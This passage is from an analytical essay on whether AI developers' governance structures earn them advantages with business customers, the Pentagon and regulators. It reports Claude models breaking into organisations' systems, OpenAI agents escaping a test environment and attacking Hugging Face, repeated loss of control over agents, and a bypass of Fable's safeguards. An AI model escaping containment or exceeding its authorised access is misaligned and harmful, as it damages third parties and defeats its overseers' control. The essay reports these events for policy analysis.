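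Price cuts explain part of the change. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. It would have needed about $1.4 billion more in revenue to match the second quarter's increase, so the cuts explain a little over 40 percent of the gap if they did nothing to raise usage. Lower prices probably did raise usage, in which case the net loss of revenue was smaller and other causes mattered more.

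News reports in August said that Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes, and spending on its tokens on Ramp fell by 13 percent in September. A supporter of the advantage claim could attribute the fall to weakening governance, but the arrival of a strong competitor and cheaper models could also explain it. Anthropic still took most of the token spending on Ramp in late October, and any customers who left over the founders' votes did so quietly and in small numbers.

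The slowdown doesn't prove that governance is worthless to customers. Anthropic had its trust both when revenue was more than doubling each quarter and when it was not, so the trust's existence explains neither. The trust might have made the slowdown milder by keeping some cautious customers from leaving, but any such effect was too weak to prevent the slowdown when a competitor improved. OpenAI said its annualised enterprise revenue doubled in the same quarter.

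### A safety rule that customers disliked

The dispute over data storage reveals more about what businesses want. In June 2026, when Anthropic released version 5 of its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, it announced that it would keep every prompt and response for 30 days to look for cyberattacks and other misuse. It promised not to train its models on this data. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company admitted the rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

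Customers objected to Anthropic's data retention policy, and competitors did not adopt it. OpenAI announced in August that eligible customers could use its models with no data stored, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, Kharazian described adoption of Fable 5 as mediocre, though he did not necessarily attribute this to the policy.

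Anthropic relented in September and, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable until a new system was ready. More than 100 customers, in fields such as finance, healthcare and law, helped develop that system, which Anthropic began to release in late November.

Under the new system, each customer still keeps 30 days of prompts and responses, but in its own cloud storage and with its own encryption keys. The cloud provider runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the data for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, the customer receives an alert with the relevant details and decides what to do. Anthropic receives an alert too, but cannot read the data.

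This episode is close to a direct test of the theory that checks on a developer let buyers trust what they can't observe, such as how it treats stored data. Anthropic had a public benefit purpose, outside trustees and an explicit promise not to misuse the data. If those had reassured businesses enough, leaving their data with Anthropic for a month should not have been a serious problem, but many wanted an arrangement in which they didn't have to trust Anthropic at all.

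Some businesses had reasons that no board could address. A bank may have a legal duty to control where its records are kept, and hackers can steal data even from a company with excellent directors. Governance therefore solves only part of the problem, whereas encryption keys held by the customer solve most of it. The dispute doesn't show that businesses distrusted Anthropic's leaders in particular.

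Any rival can offer such keys. OpenAI is testing a method that would prevent it from seeing prompts and answers, even while its models process them. A founder-controlled developer could do the same without giving anybody a veto, and its customers would have technical protection that did not depend on the founder's character. The premise that rivals cannot get the same reward while giving up less looks weak here.

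The storage rule also illustrates the problem of harm to third parties. It inconvenienced customers, while much of its benefit went to potential victims of cyberattacks. Customers got some of the benefit too, since Anthropic said that attackers sometimes use stolen company credentials. As the theory predicts, businesses resisted being inconvenienced for other people's safety. Anthropic eventually found a design that kept much of the protection with little burden on customers, but by then a rival had offered them an easier alternative.

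### Sales after safety failures

Anthropic has warned that a lapse could hurt it more than others. That warning was partly tested in the summer of 2026, when the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. This was worrying for business customers, because many of them let Claude act inside their own systems. Yet the share of businesses on Ramp that paid Anthropic rose by about a third of a percentage point in August and a quarter of a point in September.

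Those gains were much smaller than in the spring, and spending on Anthropic's tokens fell in September. The break-ins may have contributed, but sales figures cannot show how much, because price cuts, the data dispute and a better model from OpenAI came at the same time. Customers may also have given Anthropic some credit for finding and publishing most of the incidents itself, which would partly offset the harm.

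OpenAI's share of businesses did not collapse either, despite the lawsuits over alleged harm to young people. A company that uses a model to write software may consider harm to teenage chatbot users terrible but irrelevant to its purchase.

The same reasoning may apply to xAI, which Ramp calls SpaceXAI. Its Grok models have caused repeated public scandals with their text and images. Grok received only 2.2 percent of token spending on Ramp in autumn 2026, possibly because businesses were avoiding a developer with an unchecked founder and a poor reputation. However, xAI was also the fastest-growing supplier on Ramp at about the same time. Kharazian thought it was well placed to gain customers because it was following Anthropic's path from a specialised coding model to an easy-to-use product for the public.

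Grok's sales grew quickly from a small base, so the growth does not prove that businesses have forgiven Grok. But if founder control were a serious obstacle, a better coding model should not have helped this quickly. Grok's sales over the next year may be a fairer test than anything so far. If its models match Claude at programming and it still cannot win large customers, product quality would not adequately explain the failure, though Musk's politics and the scandals themselves would.

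### What buyers ask their suppliers

Advice to corporate buyers tends to focus on the product and its risks. In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the research firm Forrester told buyers that a stock-market listing does not make Claude a better model or change which developer wins their business. Forrester expected the listing to affect pricing and discipline. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* listed reliability and security among the things under scrutiny and urged buyers to reassess supplier risk, which could include governance as well as outages or bankruptcy.

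Buyers also react strongly to cost. According to Inc. Russia, the software company Mavvrik surveyed almost 400 companies in April and May 2026 and found that one in four had postponed or cancelled AI projects. Kharazian found that even large customers could get discounts from OpenAI and Anthropic when signing contracts. A developer that has to cut prices to keep its customers will find it hard to charge them extra for a trust.

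Surveys that ask buyers to rank their priorities give only a loose idea of what they would pay for. Respondents can't choose "supplier governance" if it isn't on the list, so its absence from the results doesn't show indifference. When it is listed, many will choose it because it sounds responsible. Buyers who rank security first may also be thinking partly of governance, since a chief executive who answers to nobody could decide to weaken security.

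Many American companies indirectly ask software suppliers about governance by requesting a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant assesses how a supplier protects data. The criteria include whether the supplier's board is independent of management and oversees internal controls. But the accountant checks whether directors supervise security and record-keeping, not whether they could stop a founder from releasing a model. Directors can supervise these well even at a company whose founder holds most of the votes.

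Buyers can address their worries more directly through questionnaires and contracts. A business that fears a change of strategy can ask how much notice it will get before a model is withdrawn, whether the supplier can alter its terms during the contract, and what happens to its data after a takeover. It can also demand the right to leave without penalty. Evidence of a competitive advantage would be a buyer scoring a supplier higher on a questionnaire, or an insurer charging a lower premium, because of who can overrule the supplier's chief executive. A general question about "governance" would be much weaker evidence, because in purchasing the word often refers to access controls and record-keeping.

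### How to isolate governance

A choice experiment could answer the question better than sales figures can. Researchers would recruit people who buy AI services for companies and ask them to choose between pairs of unnamed suppliers. Each supplier would have a randomly assigned price, coding score, uptime record, data policy and form of governance. Random assignment would prevent a correlation between governance and product quality, which may exist in Anthropic's case.

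The results would give a price for the check. Let p be the probability that a buyer picks supplier A over supplier B. A standard model assumes that

ln[p / (1 − p)] = gG + cC + other differences

where G is 1 if only A has an outside check, C is how many percent more A charges, and the researchers estimate g and c from the choices. Suppose that 55 percent of buyers choose the supplier with the check when everything else is equal. Then g is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Suppose also that only 40 percent choose a supplier that costs 10 percent more but is otherwise identical. Then 10c is ln(0.40/0.60), or about −0.41, so c is about −0.041. Dividing 0.20 by 0.041 gives roughly 5, which means that the typical buyer would accept a price about 5 percent higher to get the check.

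These numbers are invented, but they show why sales figures are too imprecise a measure. Five percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion would be about $850 million. That could easily pay for a board, but it is not much more than the $600 million effect of price cuts in the same quarter, and it is smaller than the shifts that commentators attributed to better or worse models. A governance advantage could be valuable without being visible in any figure that Ramp or Anthropic has published.

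The experiment could be fairly small. Researchers would need about 780 independent choices to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 55 percent preference from an even split at the usual threshold for statistical significance. About 100 buyers making eight choices each would supply that many, but one person's choices are related, so a few hundred buyers would be safer.

The descriptions of governance would need the most care. Researchers should distinguish a board that can refuse to loosen data rules from one that can dismiss the chief executive, since the OpenAI crisis of 2023 made clients nervous about the second power. Some suppliers should have a good safety record but no outside check, and others an outside check but no record, so that researchers can separate the effect of governance from that of reputation. It would also help to give half the buyers a detailed explanation of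 the arrangements and the rest only a sales-brochure description. If the outside check mattered only to buyers who had received the detailed explanation, the obstacle would be that outsiders cannot recognise it. If it mattered to neither group, better publicity would not help.

Even a good survey experiment measures only what people say they would choose. Buyers may value independent directors more in a survey than when they have a budget to meet. A developer could test this by sending a clear description of its governance to a random half of its prospective customers and comparing how many in each half sign contracts. Anthropic has enough prospective customers to run such a trial cheaply, and it has a commercial reason to do so if it believes that its structure helps sales.

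## Government as a customer

Governments have more reason than most businesses to want checks on an AI supplier, because they also have to consider people who have no contract with the supplier. But a supplier that can refuse other customers can also refuse the government. In 2026, the US Department of Defense tried to shut Anthropic out of military work because the company would not drop two restrictions on the use of Claude.

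### The contract and the two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic received clearance for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

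The military used Claude Gov, a version of Claude made for national security work. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human deciding. Both prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon typed into the model.

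In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

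Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent because they treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it, and Lin later held that against the government.

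Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began cutting off Claude within days. The formal designation followed in early March.

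### Two courts and two explanations

Hegseth relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation in April, referring to a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during a war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

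| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because contract negotiations had failed |
| Effect | Struck down one designation, the government-wide ban and the ban on dealings with contractors | Left the other designation in force |

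The courts' disagreement about the government's motive matters for the claim that commitments give companies an advantage. Lin noted that the two restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and raised its security clearance. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close here" on a contract. Lin thought the government would plausibly have made a quiet deal after punishing Anthropic in public. If she is right, the government punished Anthropic mainly for defending its terms openly.

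The appeals court majority found no causal connection between Anthropic's public statements and its designation as a supply-chain risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In April, the same court had called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the Pentagon's decision, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports. On this view, Anthropic lost the business because of the commitment itself.

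Neither explanation is encouraging for a company that hopes to profit from such commitments when selling to the federal government. If Lin's explanation is right, Anthropic might have kept both its terms and its contract by staying quiet, but other customers would then have learned little about how firmly it keeps its commitments.

The majority's reasoning could also apply to many other suppliers. The government had dropped its argument that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery, but the majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates, even without any sign of malicious intent. Judge Gregory Katsas, quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson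 dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thought this one had a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflicting ruling in California. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected a rehearing because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early December, no decision had been reported.

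The surviving designation therefore still applies. Contractors whose agreements include the relevant clauses may have to find out where they use Claude in government work, report that use, and stop it if the Pentagon tells them to. Lawyers will have to decide case by case whether these requirements extend to a contractor's own office work.

On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His description is broader than the two restrictions in the California record. He also said the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities", although the Pentagon had reportedly used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the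 talks collapsed.

### The terms that rivals accepted

The Pentagon gave OpenAI an agreement with a $200 million ceiling in June 2025, and gave Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements with the same ceiling in July. Anthropic's restrictions had apparently not affected the size of its agreement. They made a difference after January 2026, when Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use.

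OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work on 27 February, within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. Altman said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, which sounds much like Anthropic's position. But the contract allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, and its limits relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI also planned to put technical safeguards around its models, a "safety layer" that Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added more explicit wording against spying on Americans.

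The two companies' positions may have been closer in substance than the quarrel suggests. They disagreed about who would decide when the government had gone too far. A promise to obey the law constrains a government less if, as Amodei argued, the law has not caught up with the technology. Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even where the law set none.

In December 2025, Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. Google reportedly agreed the following spring to let the government use its AI for any lawful purpose on classified networks, and xAI reportedly accepted a similar standard in February.

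These three suppliers have very different governance, ranging from OpenAI's foundation-appointed board to Musk's control of xAI. All three kept access to military work, and the only company that lost it had insisted on its own restrictions. So the Pentagon seems to have cared about the terms it was offered rather than who could overrule a supplier's chief executive.

The $200 million ceilings are the most that an agency may spend, so they are not sales figures. They mainly show that the Pentagon started out treating the four suppliers alike.

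### Grok's scandals

Even xAI does not seem to have lost government work because of weak checks. In July 2025, its Grok model posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Within about a week, the Pentagon announced an agreement with the company.

Civilian officials were apparently more cautious. The magazine Wired reported that the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, dropped xAI from a planned announcement after the posts. Wired later reported that the White House had told officials to bring the company back. In September 2025 the GSA announced that agencies could have Grok for 42 cents each for 18 months. The price is not a measure of how much they trusted xAI, since OpenAI and Anthropic had offered their models for a dollar.

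A second scandal began around the turn of the year, when users used Grok to produce sexualised images of women and children. In January 2026, during the outcry, Hegseth announced that Grok would run on Pentagon networks.

This is fairly strong evidence that a bad record did not keep a founder-controlled supplier out of American government work. At most, the record seems to have caused xAI a delay of some weeks at one agency. The case is weaker evidence about how officials would treat founder control in general, because Musk is unusual. His rocket company is an important military supplier, and in September 2026 Hegseth named him a co-leader of Project Meridian, an advisory project on future military technology that Michael oversees. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the project, said taking part would give nobody an advantage in procurement, according to International Business Times UK's *Judge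 Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). Watchdog groups are suing over the project's secrecy and possible conflicts of interest.

A founder with fewer connections might have lost the contract after Grok praised Hitler. But the episode shows that an official who wanted Grok did not see Musk's unchecked power as a reason to refuse it.

### What the dispute cost and what it brought in

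Anthropic says government agencies account for less than 1 percent of its revenue. At the third quarter's annual rate of about $67 billion, 1 percent is about $670 million a year. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15 percent of revenue at that rate.

Anthropic feared much larger losses among its private customers. It told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers asked about the consequences of being associated with the company. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

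Trade associations told the court that their members had terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and faced the expense of rebuilding products. Companies that had never taken a position on autonomous weapons faced these problems because they relied on a supplier that refused a powerful customer. A bank might like Anthropic's firmness in principle and still worry that the next dispute will disrupt its own systems.

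It is unclear how much business Anthropic lost. Anthropic's own figure, reported by Reuters in September, put the cost of the designation at billions of dollars. The company's evidence in California was mostly a forecast of what would happen if the measures took full effect, and Lin had suspended most of those measures within a month.

The available sales figures nevertheless improved for Anthropic. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store at the end of February, and many people deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement. App rankings measure brief public attention better than income, since many people who download an app never pay. The share of businesses on Ramp that paid Anthropic also rose steeply that spring, though probably much more because of new coding products than because of the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic later raised $81.3 billion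 in a stock-market listing that Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* described as the largest by money raised.

The government used some of this evidence in court to argue that Anthropic could not have suffered much harm, because its valuation had risen and it still had its federal contracts. Lin replied that her injunction had restored the earlier situation. Her reply is a good reason not to treat Anthropic's growth as proof that the conflict was harmless. Nobody observed the effects of a complete ban on dealing with military contractors, which include many large American technology companies.

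Because government sales are so small, a modest change in private sales would outweigh them. A 1 percent increase in commercial revenue would more than replace all of Anthropic's government revenue, while a 5 percent loss would cost it about $3.4 billion a year. The commercial result of the refusal therefore depends almost entirely on how other customers reacted, but the figures do not show how much that reaction, rather than other factors, affected Anthropic's sales in 2026.

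The risk remains. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that government hostility could spread to commercial customers, and that its public positions could lead to unfavourable treatment in public procurement, among other consequences.

### Who decided to refuse

The restrictions came from a usage policy, and Anthropic's managers defended them. Amodei handled the correspondence with Michael. He and Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, attended the February meeting. Amodei gave the final refusal in his own name, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. In its account of the negotiations, the California court mentions no role for the trust and no decision by the board.

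Directors probably discussed the matter privately, given that the president had threatened to use his full powers against the company. But there is no public evidence that Amodei wanted to concede or that the directors stopped him from doing so. The trust's appointees were also still a minority of the board.

Anthropic's legal form may have helped a little. Axios suggested that its status as a public benefit corporation arguably played a prominent part in the dispute. Directors of such a company can more easily defend turning down money to serve its purpose. But directors of an ordinary company could have defended this refusal too, since the contract was a tiny part of revenue and giving in might have angered staff and customers. A founder who held all the votes could also have refused, without having to justify the decision to anyone.

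If outside trustees had held a real veto, Amodei could have argued that he had no authority to accept, like the agent in Schelling's example whose directors have set his limit. He instead based his argument on conscience and Claude's reliability. Claiming to lack authority probably would not have worked better. Hegseth could turn to other suppliers and objected to any vendor's veto, so telling him that outside trustees held one might have made matters worse.

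The refusal is still good evidence that Anthropic's managers will sometimes keep a commitment under severe pressure, but it is poor evidence that the company's commitments bind in general. The revised Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the pledge to pause training, took effect on 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth. Within one week, Anthropic abandoned one published commitment and risked its relationship with the government to keep another. Its leaders seem to have kept the one they thought worth defending. A customer trying to predict what Anthropic would do next time would need to understand its leaders' priorities, and the charter would be of little help.

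### One administration or governments in general

Defenders of the Pentagon would say that any government should avoid a supplier that can refuse it during a war. The America First Policy Institute, which is allied with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold critical technology or place conditions on it creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. The institute also argues that officials accountable to the public should decide how to fight.

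According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of the restrictions. A commander would have good reason to dislike that arrangement. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies, and the arrangement Michael described was an offer to make exceptions to those policies.

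The main evidence against seeing the dispute as a government buyer's normal response is how the government acted before and after it. The Pentagon accepted the restrictions for about two years, under two presidents. After the break, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, and White House officials discussed it with Amodei in talks that Lin's order calls "productive and constructive". Just Security's *The War on Anthropic* describes the designation as a pretext for unlawful punishment. Trump's own statement made a political objection, calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company".

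Former military leaders, technology trade groups and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute says it filed the only brief supporting the government in the Washington case. These filings suggest that many people close to defence procurement thought the government's response was abnormal, but such support does not bring in revenue.

Both readings are probably partly right. A buyer with several similar suppliers will tend to prefer the one that imposes the fewest conditions, and a less hostile administration might have let Anthropic's contract lapse. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to let it lapse. The attempt to cut Anthropic off from other companies' business was unusual and probably depended on this president and defence secretary. But the Washington ruling would make it easier for a future administration to repeat parts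 of that attempt.

Purchases outside the United States could show whether other governments value a supplier that keeps its terms. The most promising example is Britain, whose technology ministry chose Anthropic in January 2026 to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's public services website. But the ministry made that choice before the dispute became an open break, and it had signed a general cooperation agreement with OpenAI the previous summer. The announcement did not suggest that Anthropic's trust had influenced the choice. By contrast, El Salvador announced a plan with xAI in December 2025 to bring Grok to more than a million schoolchildren, despite Grok's antisemitic posts that summer.

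No foreign government is known to have chosen Anthropic because somebody can overrule its chief executive, or because it had refused the Pentagon. European Union rules would make such a choice hard to justify, because the criteria for awarding a public contract must relate to what the authority is buying and cannot concern a bidder's general corporate policy. A city could give extra points for a binding promise about the city's data, but probably not for an independent board. Any advantage in European procurement would therefore have to come from specific contract terms, which a founder-controlled company can also offer.

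Foreign governments may also worry more about the US government than about Amodei. In summer 2026 an American export order led Anthropic to switch off its top models for every customer, because it had no other way to exclude foreign nationals in time, according to an executive quoted in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might drift towards domestic suppliers after such interventions. Even if Anthropic's trustees elected highly independent directors, they might still be unable to promise foreign governments continued access.

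## Regulators and lawmakers

A government can choose which AI companies to buy from, but it has to regulate all of them. It can still supervise some more closely than others, and its officials can choose whose advice to take when they write new rules. If an independent board and binding commitments earn a company better treatment, the company should get quicker approvals, lighter supervision or more influence over the law.

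The argument for lighter supervision is that regulators have too few inspectors to watch everything, and can spend less time on a company if they know its own directors would stop a dangerous release. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration similarly exempts workplaces with strong safety programmes from routine inspections. Regulators can also find out more easily than customers whether such a check is binding, because they can demand documents and question directors.

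A company with checks may also gain when the law changes. Suppose a lab can set up outside audits now for 50 (all figures here are invented). If it waits and the state later requires them, rushing to comply and delaying a product will cost it 80 in total. If no law passes, waiting costs nothing. Leaving running costs aside, acting now is cheaper on average only if the chance of a law is above 62.5 percent (50/80). Once the lab has spent the 50, though, it has a reason to want the law, because the law would cost it nothing more but would cost each unprepared rival 80.

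Both benefits assume that officials see a check as a reason to relax. They may instead see it as something to enforce.

### What OpenAI had to promise

OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring is the most useful case because officials negotiated directly over the company's governance. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, which is incorporated in Delaware. The attorney general there represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity. OpenAI therefore needed to satisfy Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where the nonprofit held its charitable assets.

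In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the whole business while the nonprofit turned to charitable work in fields such as health care and education. It dropped that plan the following spring, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to keep the nonprofit in charge. Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser for her review, which lasted more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta said his investigation lasted a year and a half in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

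The two officials agreed not to object once OpenAI had accepted their conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole right to appoint the business's directors and can also remove them. On safety and security matters, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The foundation also kept its Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to a model or halt its release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the board of the business, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

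The California Department of Justice (2025) signed an agreement with OpenAI that gives Bonta's office several ways to monitor the company. Senior executives must be available to meet his staff every quarter, and members of a foundation committee twice a year. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors, and Bonta can hire experts to review such plans at the foundation's expense. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent.

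The table follows a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that had opposed the original plan.

| | 2019 to 2025 | OpenAI's proposal of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's votes | The choice of directors, and approval of safety and security decisions |
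| Can the attorneys general oversee the business? | Yes, through the nonprofit | Hardly at all | Yes, through the nonprofit's powers and the agreed conditions |
| Must most directors be independent? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the nonprofit govern artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human work? | Yes | No | No |

OpenAI's existing governance made the approval easier in one respect, because several conditions only preserved what the company already had. For instance, the safety committee had held its main powers since September 2024, and the agreement keeps the committee's approval right "consistent with current practice". OpenAI therefore lost little by conceding these points, as the theory predicts.

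OpenAI needed the attorneys general's agreement only because a nonprofit controlled it. That requirement led to more than a year of negotiation, which a founder-controlled company would have avoided. Anthropic, which no charity controls, added its founder share in under five months after asking its shareholders.

OpenAI's promises became harder to drop than Anthropic's pledge to pause training, because an official can go to court to enforce them, while Anthropic could withdraw its pledge by itself. This may have reassured some customers, but the share of businesses on Ramp that paid OpenAI was no higher six months later.

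Critics doubted that the foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain noted that the other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

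Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second director who serves only on that board. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on the board of the business too, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website that grades the company on its promises.

Not For Private Gain nevertheless said the attorneys general might oversee OpenAI more in practice than before. Previously they could intervene under general charity law but seldom had a reason to investigate. Now they hold regular meetings and have specific terms to check.

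### California sues

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI, less than 13 months after he had approved its restructuring. He blamed a company culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

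Bonta's office had helped design OpenAI's checks and presumably knew them better than any other outsider. The safety committee's remit covers both the development and the release of OpenAI's models, so it included the tests that went wrong. If strong internal checks bring lighter supervision, the effect should have appeared in this case, but Bonta named the foundation as a defendant alongside the business.

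The regular meetings do not seem to have created much trust either. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. But an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

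The lawsuit should not be attributed to OpenAI's structure. It relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which apply to companies of every kind. Bonta had also opened an investigation in January into sexual images that people made with Grok, the model of founder-controlled xAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In both cases he was responding to something a model had done.

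OpenAI's governance mattered less to the lawsuit than its public statements. The company had repeatedly said that it tested its models in secure environments under close supervision, and Bonta calls those assurances misleading. A company that had promised less would have given him fewer statements to challenge. People who argue that published safety commitments give companies an advantage tend to overlook this legal risk, though it falls mainly on companies that fail to keep their commitments.

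Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. He evidently did not consider the foundation's committee an adequate substitute.

### Export restrictions on Claude

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first major use of American export controls against AI models rather than chips.

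Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The order followed a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, which had found what the government called a way around those safeguards. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that similar ones worked on other public models, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

In late June the department let about 100 American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models. Anthropic had added filters to block harmful cybersecurity requests, which also meant temporarily sending some routine coding tasks to an older model. The company also promised to give the government access to models before release and to share what it learned about misuse, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*.

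The models' dangerous abilities are the most natural explanation for the order. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners, and OpenAI complied while objecting to the practice. OpenAI had different governance and a better relationship with the administration, yet it faced a similar demand because its model had similar abilities.

However, OpenAI received a request before its wider release, while Anthropic received an order that removed models its customers were already using. The timing of the releases and Amazon's warning may explain the difference. The administration's hostility to Anthropic may also explain it, since the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk only three months earlier. The available facts aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

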